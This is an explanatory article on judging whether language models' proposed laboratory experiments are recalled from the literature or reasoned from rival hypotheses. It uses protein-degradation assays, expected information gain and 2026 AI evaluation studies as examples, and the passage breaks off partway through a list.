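# Telling Recalled Assays from Reasoned Experiments in AI Research Proposals

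## What makes an experiment separate rival hypotheses

An assay is a laboratory procedure that measures a defined property of a sample, such as how much of a protein a cell contains or how fast an enzyme works. Choosing assays is a large part of planning research in biology and chemistry, and scientists now use large language models for some of this planning. When asked how to investigate a finding, a model often names the standard assay, the one that published work on the subject usually uses.

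The standard assay is often the correct choice. A model that proposes it may have worked out which explanations of the finding remain open and chosen a procedure whose result would tell them apart, or it may have repeated a pairing of question and procedure that is common in its training text. The two proposals can read the same, but when a problem differs from the usual one, a choice copied from the literature may be the wrong experiment. Telling copying from reasoning requires an account of what makes an experiment a good choice, and scientists and statisticians had worked out most of that account before language models existed.

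### How a model learns which assay goes with which question

The Western blot is a standard assay. A researcher breaks cells open, separates their proteins by size on a gel, transfers them to a membrane and adds an antibody that binds the protein of interest. The strength of the resulting band indicates how much of the protein the cells held. Ha, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Brief guide to western blot assays*, call it one of the most widely applied techniques for detecting proteins. *Blind spots on western blots* surveys publishing practice in 551 articles with such blots, all from top-quartile journals in neuroscience and cell biology.

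A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, including scientific papers. Methods sections suit this kind of learning because they use stock phrases. Descriptions of the cycloheximide chase are an example. In this assay, researchers add cycloheximide to stop cells from making protein, then track how fast the existing protein disappears. *DGAT2 reduction and lipid dysregulation drive psoriasis development in keratinocyte-specific SPRY1-deficient mice* begins its description with "To assess protein stability, a cycloheximide chase assay was performed." *USP4‐Dependent CHAF1B Stabilization Regulates Distinct SETDB1 Ubiquitin States*, a study of liver cancer, has nearly the same sentence. In both studies, researchers collected cells at 0, 2, 4 and 8 hours and ran Western blots on them. *Inefficient maturation of disease-linked mutant forms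 of the KCC2 potassium-chloride cotransporter* also uses the chase to assess protein stability, for a different protein and a different disease.

A model trained on many passages that pair protein stability with cycloheximide chase could complete "to measure protein stability" with "cycloheximide chase" without considering what the assay would rule out. These passages show that the pairing can be learned, but not how any particular model learned it. A model can also learn from the careful explanations in the literature of why the chase works.

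### One falling protein, two explanations

Suppose that a drug lowers the amount of a certain protein in cells. The cells may be making the protein more slowly, or they may be destroying it faster. These are rival hypotheses: explanations of the same observation that cannot all be the correct one. (A drug could do both things at once, so strictly the rivals are "only slower synthesis" and "only faster degradation".)

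Alvarez-Castelao, Ruiz-Rivas and Castaño (2012), in *A Critical Appraisal of Quantitative Studies of Protein Degradation*, use a simple equation for the amount of a protein, *P*, over time:

dP/dt = M × R − P × (D + V)

When production and loss balance, the amount of protein is *M* × *R* / (*D* + *V*), where *M* is the number of messenger RNA copies that encode the protein, *R* is the rate at which each copy yields protein, *D* is the rate constant for degradation, and *V* is the rate at which growing cells dilute their contents. The drug could therefore halve the amount by halving *M* × *R* or by doubling *D* + *V*.

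In an invented example, cells that do not divide (*V* = 0) each make 100 molecules of the protein an hour, and the degradation constant *D* is 0.1 per hour. Once cycloheximide stops synthesis, only degradation changes the protein level, which falls exponentially with a half-life of ln 2 / *D*.

| | Amount once the cells have settled | Half-life in a cycloheximide chase | Share left after 8 hours of chase |
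|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 1,000 molecules | 6.9 hours | 45% |
| Drug halves synthesis | 500 molecules | 6.9 hours | 45% |
| Drug doubles degradation | 500 molecules | 3.5 hours | 20% |

A Western blot of the settled cells measures the first column. Both rivals predict 500 molecules there, so a better antibody or more samples would not help. The chase measures the other two columns, where the predictions differ. This makes it a discriminating experiment, one whose likely results differ between the rival hypotheses. Its advantage comes from stopping synthesis first rather than from the measuring technique, since researchers usually read out the chase with a series of Western blots too. In *Ubiquitin-Conjugating Enzymes Ubc1 and Ubc4 Mediate the Turnover of Hap4*, for instance, the researchers sampled yeast every five minutes for 15 minutes, measured the bands on the blots, and fitted an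 exponential curve to calculate the half-life.

Scientists do confuse the amount of a protein with its rate of destruction. In a common experiment, researchers block the proteasome, the cell's main machinery for breaking down proteins, see the protein of interest rise, and conclude that the proteasome normally destroys it. Alvarez-Castelao and colleagues object that the same inhibitors can also raise synthesis. In their earlier work on short-lived fluorescent proteins, most of the rise came from increased gene activity, and blocking that activity prevented the rise. They also re-examine data from Kim and colleagues, in which phosphofructokinase, an enzyme of sugar metabolism, rose about threefold during eight hours with a proteasome inhibitor. The enzyme has a half-life of 40 to 70 hours. Even if the inhibitor had stopped its degradation completely, eight hours of ordinary synthesis would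 have added only about 14%, so the cells must have been making more of it.

*The effects of proteasomal inhibition on synaptic proteostasis* also warns that blots of total protein cannot separate an inhibitor's effect on degradation from its effect on synthesis. Thomas, Iellici and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *A Gold-PROTAC Degrades the Oncogenic Tyrosine Kinase MERTK* about methods that measure thousands of proteins at once, but only at the end of the experiment.

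### Excluding a rival

The principle behind the example is that a test is useful when it can rule something out. *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture that the geologist T. C. Chamberlin published in 1890, sets out half of this principle. Chamberlin warned that an investigator who has thought of one explanation grows fond of it, looks for facts that support it and neglects other facts. His remedy was to consider every reasonable explanation from the start, so that the investigator, like the parent of a family, would not favour one. He also expected each hypothesis to suggest its own tests, and conflicts between hypotheses to make it clearer which facts would tell them apart.

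The biophysicist John Platt turned this into a procedure in *Strong Inference* (1964). He asked why some fields, especially molecular biology, advanced so much faster than others, and answered that their members regularly took the same steps: devise alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat with the hypotheses that survive. In one of his examples, nineteenth-century chemists wanted to know whether the bonds in the benzene ring alternate between two kinds or are all equivalent. If they alternate, there should be five versions of benzene with two substituents; if they are equivalent, there should be three. There are three, and chemists could settle the question without precise measurement because the two hypotheses gave different whole numbers.

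Platt also proposed that anyone who hears an experiment described can test it by asking what hypothesis it disproves. The Western blot of the drug-treated cells disproves neither rival. It does exclude a third possibility, that the drug leaves the amount unchanged, so it was a sensible experiment at an earlier stage. The chase disproves whichever rival predicted the wrong half-life. Platt contrasted "problem-oriented" scientists with "method-oriented" ones, who keep applying a favourite technique whether or not the question calls for it.

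His account doesn't cover experiments that only make a hypothesis less likely. The benzene result was clean, but most results in biology are noisy, so experiments there weaken a hypothesis more often than they exclude it. Comparing such experiments requires measuring how much less likely each one makes the hypothesis.

### Measuring how well an experiment separates the rivals

Statisticians supplied one in the form of expected information gain: the average reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses that an experiment's result will bring. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. For hypotheses with probabilities *p*, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

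H = −Σ p × log₂ p

and the expected information gain of an experiment is

H before the experiment − the average of H after it,

where the average runs over the possible results, each weighted by its probability.

If slower synthesis and faster degradation are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is correct. Suppose that, under either hypothesis, a Western blot has a 0.9 probability of showing a clear fall in the protein and a 0.1 probability of failing or being ambiguous. If the fall appears, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the same 0.9, so the odds stay even. They also stay even if the blot fails or is ambiguous. The expected information gain is therefore 0 bits, even though the researcher could predict the result with 90% confidence.

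Suppose the chase has a 0.9 probability of showing that the protein disappears faster in treated cells if the drug speeds degradation, and a 0.1 probability if it slows synthesis. The two hypotheses start at even odds, so the overall probability of this result is one half. If it occurs, the hypotheses have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which leaves about 0.47 bits of entropy. The opposite result reverses these probabilities and leaves the same entropy. The expected gain is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

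The probabilities are illustrative, not measured error rates. A second chase, if its errors are independent of the first, brings the total to about 0.74 bits, while more blots add nothing. The gain also depends on how sure the researcher already is. Someone already 90% sure that the drug speeds degradation can expect only about 0.21 bits from a single chase, because there is less left to learn.

The measure comes from Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which adapted it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Lindley intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision. Within about a decade, other statisticians were designing experiments to choose between rival models. Hunter and Reiner's simple 1965 rule, as restated in *Robust discrimination designs* (Wiens, 2009), is to fit both candidate equations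 to the data so far, then take the next measurement under the conditions where their predictions differ most. The method in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) handles any number of candidate mechanisms and recalculates the most discriminating conditions after every experiment.

Box and Hill aimed to maximise the same quantity as the worked example, entropy before the experiment minus expected entropy after it. The integral was hard to compute in 1967, so they maximised an upper bound on the expected reduction instead. In *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) found it odd to maximise an upper bound, which does not guarantee a large gain. They also noted that the bound can favour experiments that reveal a great deal about hypotheses the data have nearly ruled out. The bound can also be loose. For the chase it is about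 1.27 bits, although there was only one bit of uncertainty to remove. It still ranks the chase above the blot, for which it is zero.

In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), Yuh, Park and colleagues apply this approach by having a language model propose candidate equations, while a separate numerical program fits them and picks the next experiment by expected information gain. In their example, a drug slows an enzyme, either by competing with the enzyme's substrate (the molecule it acts on) or by attaching elsewhere on the enzyme. The first measurements may fit both explanations equally well. Adding a large amount of substrate separates them, because they then predict different reaction rates.

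### What the calculation takes for granted

The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 depend on other assumptions as well as the hypotheses. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the materials and the rest of accepted theory. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment does not show which.

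The chase relies on the auxiliary assumption that cycloheximide stops synthesis and otherwise leaves the protein's decay alone. Alvarez-Castelao and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Compounds of this type switch on stress-response enzymes, which may chemically modify the protein and so change its stability. The compounds also partly inhibit the cell's own degradation machinery. Some proteins break down only with the help of a short-lived partner, which vanishes once synthesis stops. If the drug works by making cells produce more of that partner, the chase may show no acceleration, and the researcher may keep the false hypothesis. Suppose such interference lowers the chance of seeing faster decay, when the drug really does speed degradation, from 0.9 to 0.5. The expected gain then drops from 0.53 bits to about 0.15.

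Good experimenters test the assumptions they can. Thomas and colleagues were looking for proteins that a new gold-based compound marks for destruction. They used cells that had stopped dividing, so that growth would not dilute the proteins. They first tried the method on a compound with known targets, and they checked that blocking the proteasome rescued the proteins that the gold compound appeared to destroy. Of the 3,150 proteins they could follow in every sample, only 133 showed natural decay during eight hours of cycloheximide. A protein with a half-life of 60 hours would still be at 91% of its starting level after eight hours, and at 83% if a drug had doubled its rate of degradation, a difference that a blot could easily miss. An eight-hour chase that separates the hypotheses well for one protein can therefore be nearly useless for another, even when the hypotheses are worded the same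 way.

Another assumption is that the correct hypothesis is on the list. Duhem also argued that excluding one of two explanations establishes the other only if there is no third, and that a physicist can never be sure of having thought of them all. In the protein example, the obvious third explanation is that the drug does both. *Identification of a c-MYB-directed therapeutic for acute myeloid leukemia* describes a real case, in which a compound called WFA lowers the protein c-MYB. Blocking the proteasome prevented the loss, which pointed to degradation, but WFA also reduced the activity of the c-MYB gene, and the researchers concluded that the two effects were independent. Chamberlin's own example also involved joint causes. He attributed the basins of the Great Lakes to a combination of old river valleys, excavation by ice and sagging of the earth's crust, and thought the real problem was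 to determine how much each had contributed.

Wiens points out that classical methods for choosing between two models all assume that one of them has the correct form. Yuh and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, which assigns probabilities only to the equations currently in its pool. Further data will change those probabilities but cannot add a missing equation, so Yuh and colleagues keep asking the language model for new ones.

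An experiment can be the best available for separating the listed hypotheses and still measure in the wrong place. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), by Cang, gives an example from a simulated task with three variables. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, had to discover an equation by choosing measurements over 12 rounds. The equation contained a narrow peak covering 7% of the range of one variable, and the starting data missed it. Smooth curves without the peak fitted those data well and disagreed with one another only outside the peak region. GPT-6.1-Sol measured close to the point of greatest disagreement in most rounds. It entered the peak region in 1 of 32 trials and never found the equation. Sonnet 5.5, which followed disagreement less closely, entered the region in 19 trials and solved 7. Choosing points at random would have reached it in 82% of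 trials. The mechanism is general, but the numbers should not be carried over to laboratory work, because the task was simulated and neither model was calculating expected information gain.

The formula does not depend on who or what proposed the experiment. It uses only the hypotheses, their probabilities and the chance of each result under each hypothesis. If the chase is worth 0.53 bits, that value is the same whether a biochemist derived the experiment from the rate equation or a model completed a stock phrase. A proposer who reasons carefully from a mistaken belief about cycloheximide may even end up with a worse experiment than one who copies the standard choice. Chamberlin drew a similar distinction at the start of his lecture between imitative study, which follows the steps of earlier thinkers, and creative study, in which students think for themselves. In his example, one student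 demonstrates a proposition in Euclid exactly as the book does, and another uses a method of his own. But a student who works the proof out independently may also arrive at Euclid's version, and a teacher could not tell from the page alone which kind of study produced it.

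## What it means for a proposal to be recalled or reasoned

A reader of an experimental proposal is like the teacher with the Euclid proof. The reader can tell from the text whether the experiment separates the rival hypotheses, but not whether the model chose it for that reason, because that depends on how the model produced the proposal. Either answer to the first question can occur with either answer to the second, so there are four combinations. The table gives an example of each for the drug that halves the amount of a protein, where the rival hypotheses are slower synthesis and faster degradation.

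| | The model expected the rivals to give different results | The model followed what papers on the subject usually do |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment separates the rivals | A cycloheximide chase, because the half-life is 6.9 hours under one rival and 3.5 under the other | A cycloheximide chase, because "protein stability" usually goes with it |
| The experiment does not separate them | A count of single molecules in settled cells, after a slip that made the rivals' predictions look different | A Western blot of settled cells, because papers on protein levels usually show one |

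The two chases could have the same wording, time points and controls. A grader who judges proposals by whether the assay is standard could therefore mark down the model that compared the half-lives or reward the one that completed a stock phrase.

An unusual assay does not show that a proposal was reasoned either. Counting single molecules under a microscope measures the same quantity as the Western blot, and the rival hypotheses predict the same result for that quantity. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish them, even though it is not the standard way to study a drug's effect on a protein and might look original. Careful execution would not help. Ross King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a perfectly randomised experiment may still vary something that does not distinguish the hypotheses.

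### When the model recalls the reason as well

One case is hard to classify as recalled or reasoned. Suppose the model adds that cycloheximide stops protein synthesis, so a steeper decline in treated cells would point to faster degradation. This explanation is correct, but it is also the usual justification for the assay, so the model may have recalled the assay and the explanation as a single passage. Asking the model to justify its choice might then only produce more of that passage.

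The explanation includes the condition that cycloheximide must stop the cell from making this particular protein. One model might check whether the condition holds for the protein in question, while another might include it because proposals of this kind usually do. The condition holds for most proteins, so both models write the same words. Their proposals differ only when the condition fails, because the first model will drop the assay while the second will still state the condition as if it were true.

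### Defining the difference by dependence

A reasoned proposal depends on what each rival hypothesis predicts, so it changes when those predictions change but not when only irrelevant details do. A recalled proposal follows the usual practice in the literature, so it stays the same even when the hypotheses or the system change in ways that matter.

Both halves of the first definition are necessary. A model that proposed a different assay after every change of wording would respond to all the important changes only because it responded to every change.

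The phrase "when those predictions change" should cover only changes that alter which experiments separate the rivals, since other changes can leave the best experiment the same. If the drug cut the protein to a third, and the rivals became a threefold fall in synthesis and a threefold rise in degradation, the share left after an eight-hour chase would be 45% under the first and 9% under the second. The chase would still separate the rivals despite the changed predictions, so it would not be a mistake for a model to keep proposing it. Similarly, "stays put" should allow a switch between two experiments that separate the rivals about equally well.

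A model can also keep an unsuitable assay because it lacks a fact. If it never learned that cycloheximide doesn't block the synthesis of some proteins, it will propose a cycloheximide chase for them however carefully it reasons from what it knows. A tester can tell ignorance from recall by asking about the fact in a fresh session or by stating it in the prompt. A model that answers the factual question correctly but still proposes the wrong assay had the knowledge and did not use it.

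### The protein example in four versions

The following versions apply the definition. In all of them, as before, the cells do not divide, the protein has a half-life of 6.9 hours without the drug, and the drug halves its amount.

In the original version, the cell makes the protein in the cytosol, the fluid around its internal compartments. The competing explanations are slower synthesis and faster degradation, and the cycloheximide chase distinguishes between them.

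The second version only replaces the protein's name with an invented one, so the chase is still the right answer. The prompt must state any relevant fact the model could have recalled from the real name. The half-life is the most important, because an eight-hour chase reveals little about a protein that lasts for days.

In the third version, mitochondrial ribosomes make the protein instead. Mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of a cell's energy, have their own small genome and ribosomes. According to Ogunbona and Claypool (2019), in *Emerging Roles in the Biogenesis of Cytochrome c Oxidase*, this machinery resembles that of bacteria. Antibiotics such as chloramphenicol stop it, but cycloheximide, which blocks protein synthesis in the cytosol, does not affect it. In humans it makes only 13 proteins. The vast majority of mitochondrial proteins are made in the cytosol and then move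 into the mitochondria.

An experiment on kidney tumour tissue shows the difference within a single enzyme, cytochrome *c* oxidase, which has some parts made in the cytosol and others made in the mitochondria. *Tumor Necrosis Factor Receptor-2 Signals Clear-Cell Renal Carcinoma Proliferation* raised the levels of three of these parts by activating a receptor on the cells. Cycloheximide cut the two cytosolic parts, Cox4 and Cox5b, about sevenfold and sixfold, but did not significantly reduce the mitochondrial part, Cox1.

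If the drug-treated protein is Cox1, a cycloheximide chase does not stop its production. The amount stays near 500 molecules whether the correct explanation is slower synthesis or faster degradation, so the expected information gain is close to zero. With chloramphenicol instead, the share left after eight hours is again 45% under slower synthesis and 20% under faster degradation.

Karniely, Weekes and colleagues (2016) used this version of the chase in *Human Cytomegalovirus Infection Upregulates the Mitochondrial Transcription and Translation Machineries*. They found that the virus raised the amounts of Cox1 and Cox2, another protein that mitochondria make. To test whether the proteins had also become more stable, they added chloramphenicol a day after infection and followed the levels over time. Both proteins lasted longer in infected cells. A separate measurement with radioactive methionine,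 a building block of proteins, indicated that protein synthesis in mitochondria had also risen, at least relative to synthesis in the cytosol.

The same study casts doubt on the claim that cycloheximide has no effect here. When Karniely and colleagues blocked cytosolic synthesis in uninfected cells for four hours with a different inhibitor, emetine, mitochondrial synthesis almost stopped too, probably because mitochondria rely on some short-lived protein from the cytosol. A long cycloheximide chase might therefore help a little to distinguish slower synthesis from faster degradation. If mitochondrial synthesis ran normally for four hours and then stopped, 67% of the protein would remain at eight hours under slower synthesis and 45% under faster degradation. But the delay before mitochondrial synthesis stops may vary between cells, since infected cells kept up their mitochondrial synthesis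 where uninfected cells lost it. A drug that changed this delay could produce a difference unrelated to degradation, so chloramphenicol remains the better choice.

The fourth version returns to the ordinary protein but changes the rival explanations. The drug now reduces either transcription, the copying of the gene into messenger RNA, or translation, the making of protein from that RNA. In the rate equation, reduced transcription halves *M*, the number of RNA copies, and reduced translation halves *R*, the protein that each copy yields. Neither changes the degradation constant, so the chase gives 45% in both cases. Measuring the messenger RNA distinguishes them, because it should fall by half if the drug reduces transcription and stay level if it reduces translation. Karniely and colleagues reasoned this way about two other proteins that the virus increased. The messenger RNA for both had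 also risen, which they took as support for transcriptional control.

| Version | Share left after an 8-hour cycloheximide chase, under each rival | Right answer | A model that recalls the usual assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% or 20% | Cycloheximide chase | Cycloheximide chase |
| Renamed protein | 45% or 20% | Cycloheximide chase | Cycloheximide chase |
| Protein that mitochondria make | About 100% under both, while mitochondrial synthesis continues | Chloramphenicol chase | Cycloheximide chase |
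| Less transcription or less translation | 45% under both | Measure the messenger RNA | Cycloheximide chase |

A model that always names the cycloheximide chase is right twice and wrong twice. Its 50% average would make it seem to reason unreliably, so evaluators need to look at the pattern of its answers.

Recall can also be more specific than the last column assumes. The mitochondrial exception is published, and laboratories use it routinely. *Autophagy facilitates adaptation of budding yeast to respiratory growth by recycling serine* describes an experiment in which researchers blocked cytosolic translation with cycloheximide, labeled new mitochondrial proteins with radioactive methionine for half an hour, and then added chloramphenicol to stop mitochondrial translation. A model may have learned to pair "mitochondria" with "chloramphenicol" just as it learned to pair "stability" with "cycloheximide".

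Two further versions would expose that habit. One uses Cox4, which works in mitochondria but is made in the cytosol, so cycloheximide is again the correct inhibitor. The other combines the third and fourth versions. The protein is Cox1, and the rival explanations are less transcription and less translation. A chloramphenicol chase cannot distinguish between these, so the right answer is to measure the messenger RNA in the mitochondria.

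*Human mitochondria require mtRF1 for translation termination at non-canonical stop codons* describes a real problem of this kind. Cells without mtRF1, a protein that helps mitochondrial ribosomes finish translation, had fewer ribosomes on the messenger RNA for Cox1. The researchers measured that RNA to see whether there was simply less of it for ribosomes to occupy, and found a drop of about 50%. This result is also a reason for caution about the fourth version's right answer, because mtRF1 acts in translation, and a fault in translation can lower the amount of messenger RNA. A careful proposal would therefore add a direct measurement of transcription.

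### Why one proposal cannot settle the matter

The definition depends on what a model would propose in other circumstances, which a single proposal does not show. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) turns this into a formal proposition about AI agents, which are language models that act in steps, using tools and reading the results. The agents in the paper receive a question and a dataset, run code to analyse the data, and give an answer.

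Zhang and Li call an agent's answer evidence-grounded if it responds correctly to three kinds of edit to the data. A null edit doesn't change the right answer, so the agent's answer should stay the same. A withdrawal removes the evidence for the original answer, so the agent should change its answer or report that the data are inconclusive. A reversal, which they call a flip, makes the data support a different answer, so the agent should switch to it.

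The proposition is that no score computed from one run on the unaltered data can determine whether the answer was grounded. In their notation, such a score is a function *M*(τ, *a*, *c*\*), where τ is the record of everything the agent did and saw, *a* is its answer, and *c*\* is the answer in the marking key. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any run on the original data, with its complete record and its final answer.
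2. Imagine an agent that produces exactly this run on the original data, but switches its answer when an edit makes the data support another option.
3. Imagine another agent that also produces exactly this run on the original data, but keeps its old answer after the edit.
4. The score has the same inputs for both agents, so it must be the same for both. Only one of them gives answers that follow the evidence, so the score cannot show which kind of agent produced the run.

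The proof applies to a record of any length or quality. A hundred pages of sound analysis would leave the same gap, because the second agent produces those pages too. Repeating the run on the same data would not close it either, since the two agents can agree every time. The gap also has practical consequences. In their own experiments, Zhang and Li found agents that kept a correct answer after the evidence for it was gone.

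Zhang and Li prove this for answers to questions about data. Extending the proof to proposed experiments is an inference, but a short one, because no step depends on what the answer is about. The prompt describing the cells and the rival explanations replaces the data, and the proposed experiment replaces the answer. Two proposers might write the same flawless case for the cycloheximide chase, though only one of them would switch to chloramphenicol if the protein were Cox1. Anyone who marks only the original proposals must give them equal marks.

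The three kinds of edit also apply here. Renaming the protein is a null edit. Switching to the mitochondrial protein or to the new rival explanations is a reversal, because each change makes a different experiment the right one. A withdrawal could restrict the laboratory to Western blots of settled cells, so that no available experiment would separate slower synthesis from faster degradation. A reasoned reply would include that conclusion.

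The check that an edit has worked is harder to carry over to proposals. Zhang and Li choose a statistic in advance for each question, such as which cell type has the highest average activity of a gene, and recompute it after every edit to confirm which answer the data now support. Proposals have no such statistic, so someone must work out which experiments separate the rivals in each version, and there may be several. In the original version, for example, a researcher could also feed the cells radioactive methionine and measure how fast they build it into the protein.

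The proposition still allows weaker conclusions from a single proposal. It shows that both kinds of agent are possible, not that they are equally likely, and a model that reasons may be much more likely to produce some proposals than one that recalls. It also applies only to scores that use the record and the answer. A method that examined the computation inside the model would have more evidence.

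### Objections to the definition

Experienced scientists recall assays too. A biochemist who wants to know how long a protein lasts may choose cycloheximide out of habit. If the biochemist would drop it on learning that the protein was Cox1, the choice depends on the relevant facts, and the definition counts it as reasoned even though it took no thought. Zhang and Li treat prior knowledge in the same way. Their measure does not penalize it, and requires only that the answer remain responsive to the evidence in the current run. A biochemist who would use cycloheximide anyway is one of Platt's method-oriented scientists, and the definition classes that proposal as recalled, as it would a model's.

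A more radical objection, which comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is that a system could respond correctly to every edit without reasoning at all. Block was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. His counterexample, as described in McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), is a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party comes across as an ordinary person. The machine takes what the human has typed so far, finds a stored conversation that begins the same way, and prints the next line. It would seem to converse normally, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two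 systems could behave alike in all possible circumstances while only one of them was intelligent.

A similar table could pair every possible prompt about cells and rivals with the best experiment for that prompt. Its proposals would change whenever they should, so they would count as reasoned under the definition.

Philosophers dispute what Block's machine establishes. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott replies that something has to produce the table's entries. The table might be an intelligent program that someone has automatically converted into a faster form by working out all its possible answers beforehand, in which case we cannot simply assume that the intelligence has gone. He adds that the argument needs a fixed time limit, because an unlimited conversation would not fit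 in a simple table.

The definition is useful even if none of this is settled. "Reasoned" here describes how proposals vary with the problem, not the process inside the model. Zhang and Li are similarly careful about their own labels. They class an answer as recalled when the pattern of responses is consistent with recall, and don't claim to have observed the model recalling it. A laboratory deciding whether to rely on a model's next proposal mostly needs to know the pattern, and a complete lookup table would serve it as well as a model that reasons.

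The practical worry is an incomplete table, because any real test is finite. By the proof in the previous section, for any set of edits, two models could give the same answers to all of them and different answers to the next. A model that had memorised the answers to the four versions would pass all four and might fail a fifth.

The size of the table reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. If 20 yes-or-no facts about the cells, the protein and the rivals bear on the choice of experiment, they combine into just over a million prompts, and 40 facts combine into about a trillion. Published papers cover very few of these. A model that had memorised the right answers to half of all the prompts and was always wrong on the rest would pass ten prompts drawn at random about once in a thousand attempts. This calculation fails if testers draw on well-known exceptions, such as mitochondria and cycloheximide,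 which a model is most likely to have memorised. New combinations of facts help, as do simulated worlds with invented laws, whose exceptions no paper has described.

A third objection is that a model may have learned a general procedure from thousands of papers, and that applying it could be called recall on a larger scale. The procedure is to work out what each rival explanation predicts, then measure where the predictions differ. But the definition concerns what the proposal depends on, not where the ability came from. Students learn Platt's steps from a book, and when they apply them to a new problem, what they propose still depends on the problem.

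Learned procedures vary in breadth. A narrower one might be to find out which machinery makes the protein, block it, and follow the decay. This works for the original protein, the renamed one, Cox1 and Cox4, and it requires some inference about where the cell makes each protein. It fails when the rival hypotheses become transcription and translation, because its steps don't depend on which hypotheses are being compared. A model that follows this procedure is more accurately described as reasoning about the system but not about the hypotheses than as simply recalling or reasoning.

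That example also shows that dependence comes in degrees. A model may switch to chloramphenicol in seven runs out of ten, or choose the right inhibitor but keep a control that only made sense with the old one. A single verdict of "recalled" or "reasoned" would hide this variation, so it is better to report how often the proposal changes under each kind of edit. The comparison must allow for chance, since a model may give different answers to the same prompt. Zhang and Li account for this by comparing how often answers agree after a null edit with how often two runs agree on the unaltered data. If a model names the chase in 90% of runs on the original prompt and 60% on the Cox1 version, the 30-point difference measures dependence, and the 60% measures how much habit remains.

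### Choosing an experiment and inventing one

The task matters as well as the model, because "propose an experiment" can mean different things. King, whose group built the early robot scientists Adam and Eve, distinguishes three tasks. Conventional experimental design means working out the controls, the number of repeats and the allocation of samples when the intervention and measurement are already known. Experiment selection means choosing from a list or a range of settings, such as temperatures and concentrations. Invention means starting from a hypothesis, background knowledge, the available materials and the laboratory's capabilities, and producing a workable protocol whose possible outcomes distinguish the hypothesis from its alternatives.

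Selection lends itself to calculation. King gives an ideal rule for it:

V(H) = the minimum, over experiments *e*, of [ c(e) + Σ P(o | e, H) × V(H after *o*) ]

Here V(H) is the lowest expected cost of settling which hypothesis in the set H is correct, c(e) is the cost of an experiment, and the sum runs over its possible outcomes *o*. Finding the exact best sequence is generally impractical, so working systems use approximations, such as picking the experiment with the greatest expected information gain at each step.

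Adam held rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form and selected growth experiments to discriminate between them. In a program like this, the rivals' predictions are inputs to the calculation, so nobody needs four versions of a problem to find out whether its choices depend on them. The question arises for a language model because it generates its choice of experiment by the same process as the rest of its text.

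When a model chooses from a list of experiments, a tester can compute the value of every option and knows which is best before and after an edit. But the list also shows the model which experiments are worth considering, and a model that guesses at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time. Choosing correctly is therefore weak evidence that the model could have thought of the experiment unprompted.

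Invention requires more steps. King says the system must derive an observable difference between the hypotheses, find an intervention and a measurement that would reveal it, and arrange the physical steps without introducing a confounding factor. He writes that relatively little research has addressed this problem directly. Systems built on language models are an early step towards solving it, but they generally recombine operations and procedures from their documentation or training data. A truly novel experiment may need a new assay or apparatus.

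The four versions of the protein example require something in between. The model receives no list, but every right answer is an established procedure, so it can succeed without inventing anything. A proposal that recombines known procedures can still be reasoned. For example, a chloramphenicol chase on a protein that nobody has studied that way is reasoned if the model switched to that inhibitor because of where the cell makes the protein.

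## What a model's written reasoning can show

Zhang and Li's proof implies that a single run can't show for certain whether a model recalled or reasoned, but it can still be evidence for one or the other. The obvious evidence is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In a trace, the model might state what each rival hypothesis predicts, find where the predictions differ, and propose a measurement there. Two studies from 2026 examined large numbers of traces from research tasks, most of them simulated, and both used language models to do most of the reading.

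### Scoring the argument for an experiment

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) gave ten language models a problem from chemical kinetics. A catalyst turns a substrate into a product, and 20 candidate mechanisms could explain how. In some, catalyst molecules pair up, and in others the catalyst needs activating first or gradually stops working. The study used 200 simulated reactions. In each of five rounds, the model chose the starting concentrations of substrate, catalyst and product, and a simulator ran the reaction and took noisy measurements at six time points. A separate program then fitted all 20 mechanisms to the data so far. The model saw how well each mechanism fitted, but never the measurements themselves.

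Accuracy was the share of reactions for which the true mechanism fitted the data best after five rounds. The fitting program determines which mechanism fits best, so accuracy reflects the experiments a model chose and not the conclusion it drew from them.

Kuroki and colleagues compared the models with two methods that use no knowledge of mechanisms. Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads five experiments evenly over the possible concentrations, reached 46.5%. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which conditions will leave the least uncertainty, reached 42.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro (61.0%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (57.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (52.0%) beat both. The other seven models did about as well as one of the two methods, or worse.

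A third method, which the researchers used as a reference, beat every model. After each round, it simulates all 20 mechanisms under 100 possible conditions and picks the condition with the greatest expected information gain. This is the same quantity that separates the cycloheximide chase from the Western blot. The calculation is approximate because it fixes each mechanism's rate constants at their best-fitting values.

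To find out where the weaker models went wrong, the researchers scored four steps in the text that accompanied each proposal:

- **Belief update:** the mechanisms that the model still considers plausible match the latest fits.
- **Hypothesis discrimination:** the model identifies a specific difference between the leading mechanisms, such as whether activation is reversible.
- **Discriminative experiment design:** the proposed concentrations directly probe that difference.
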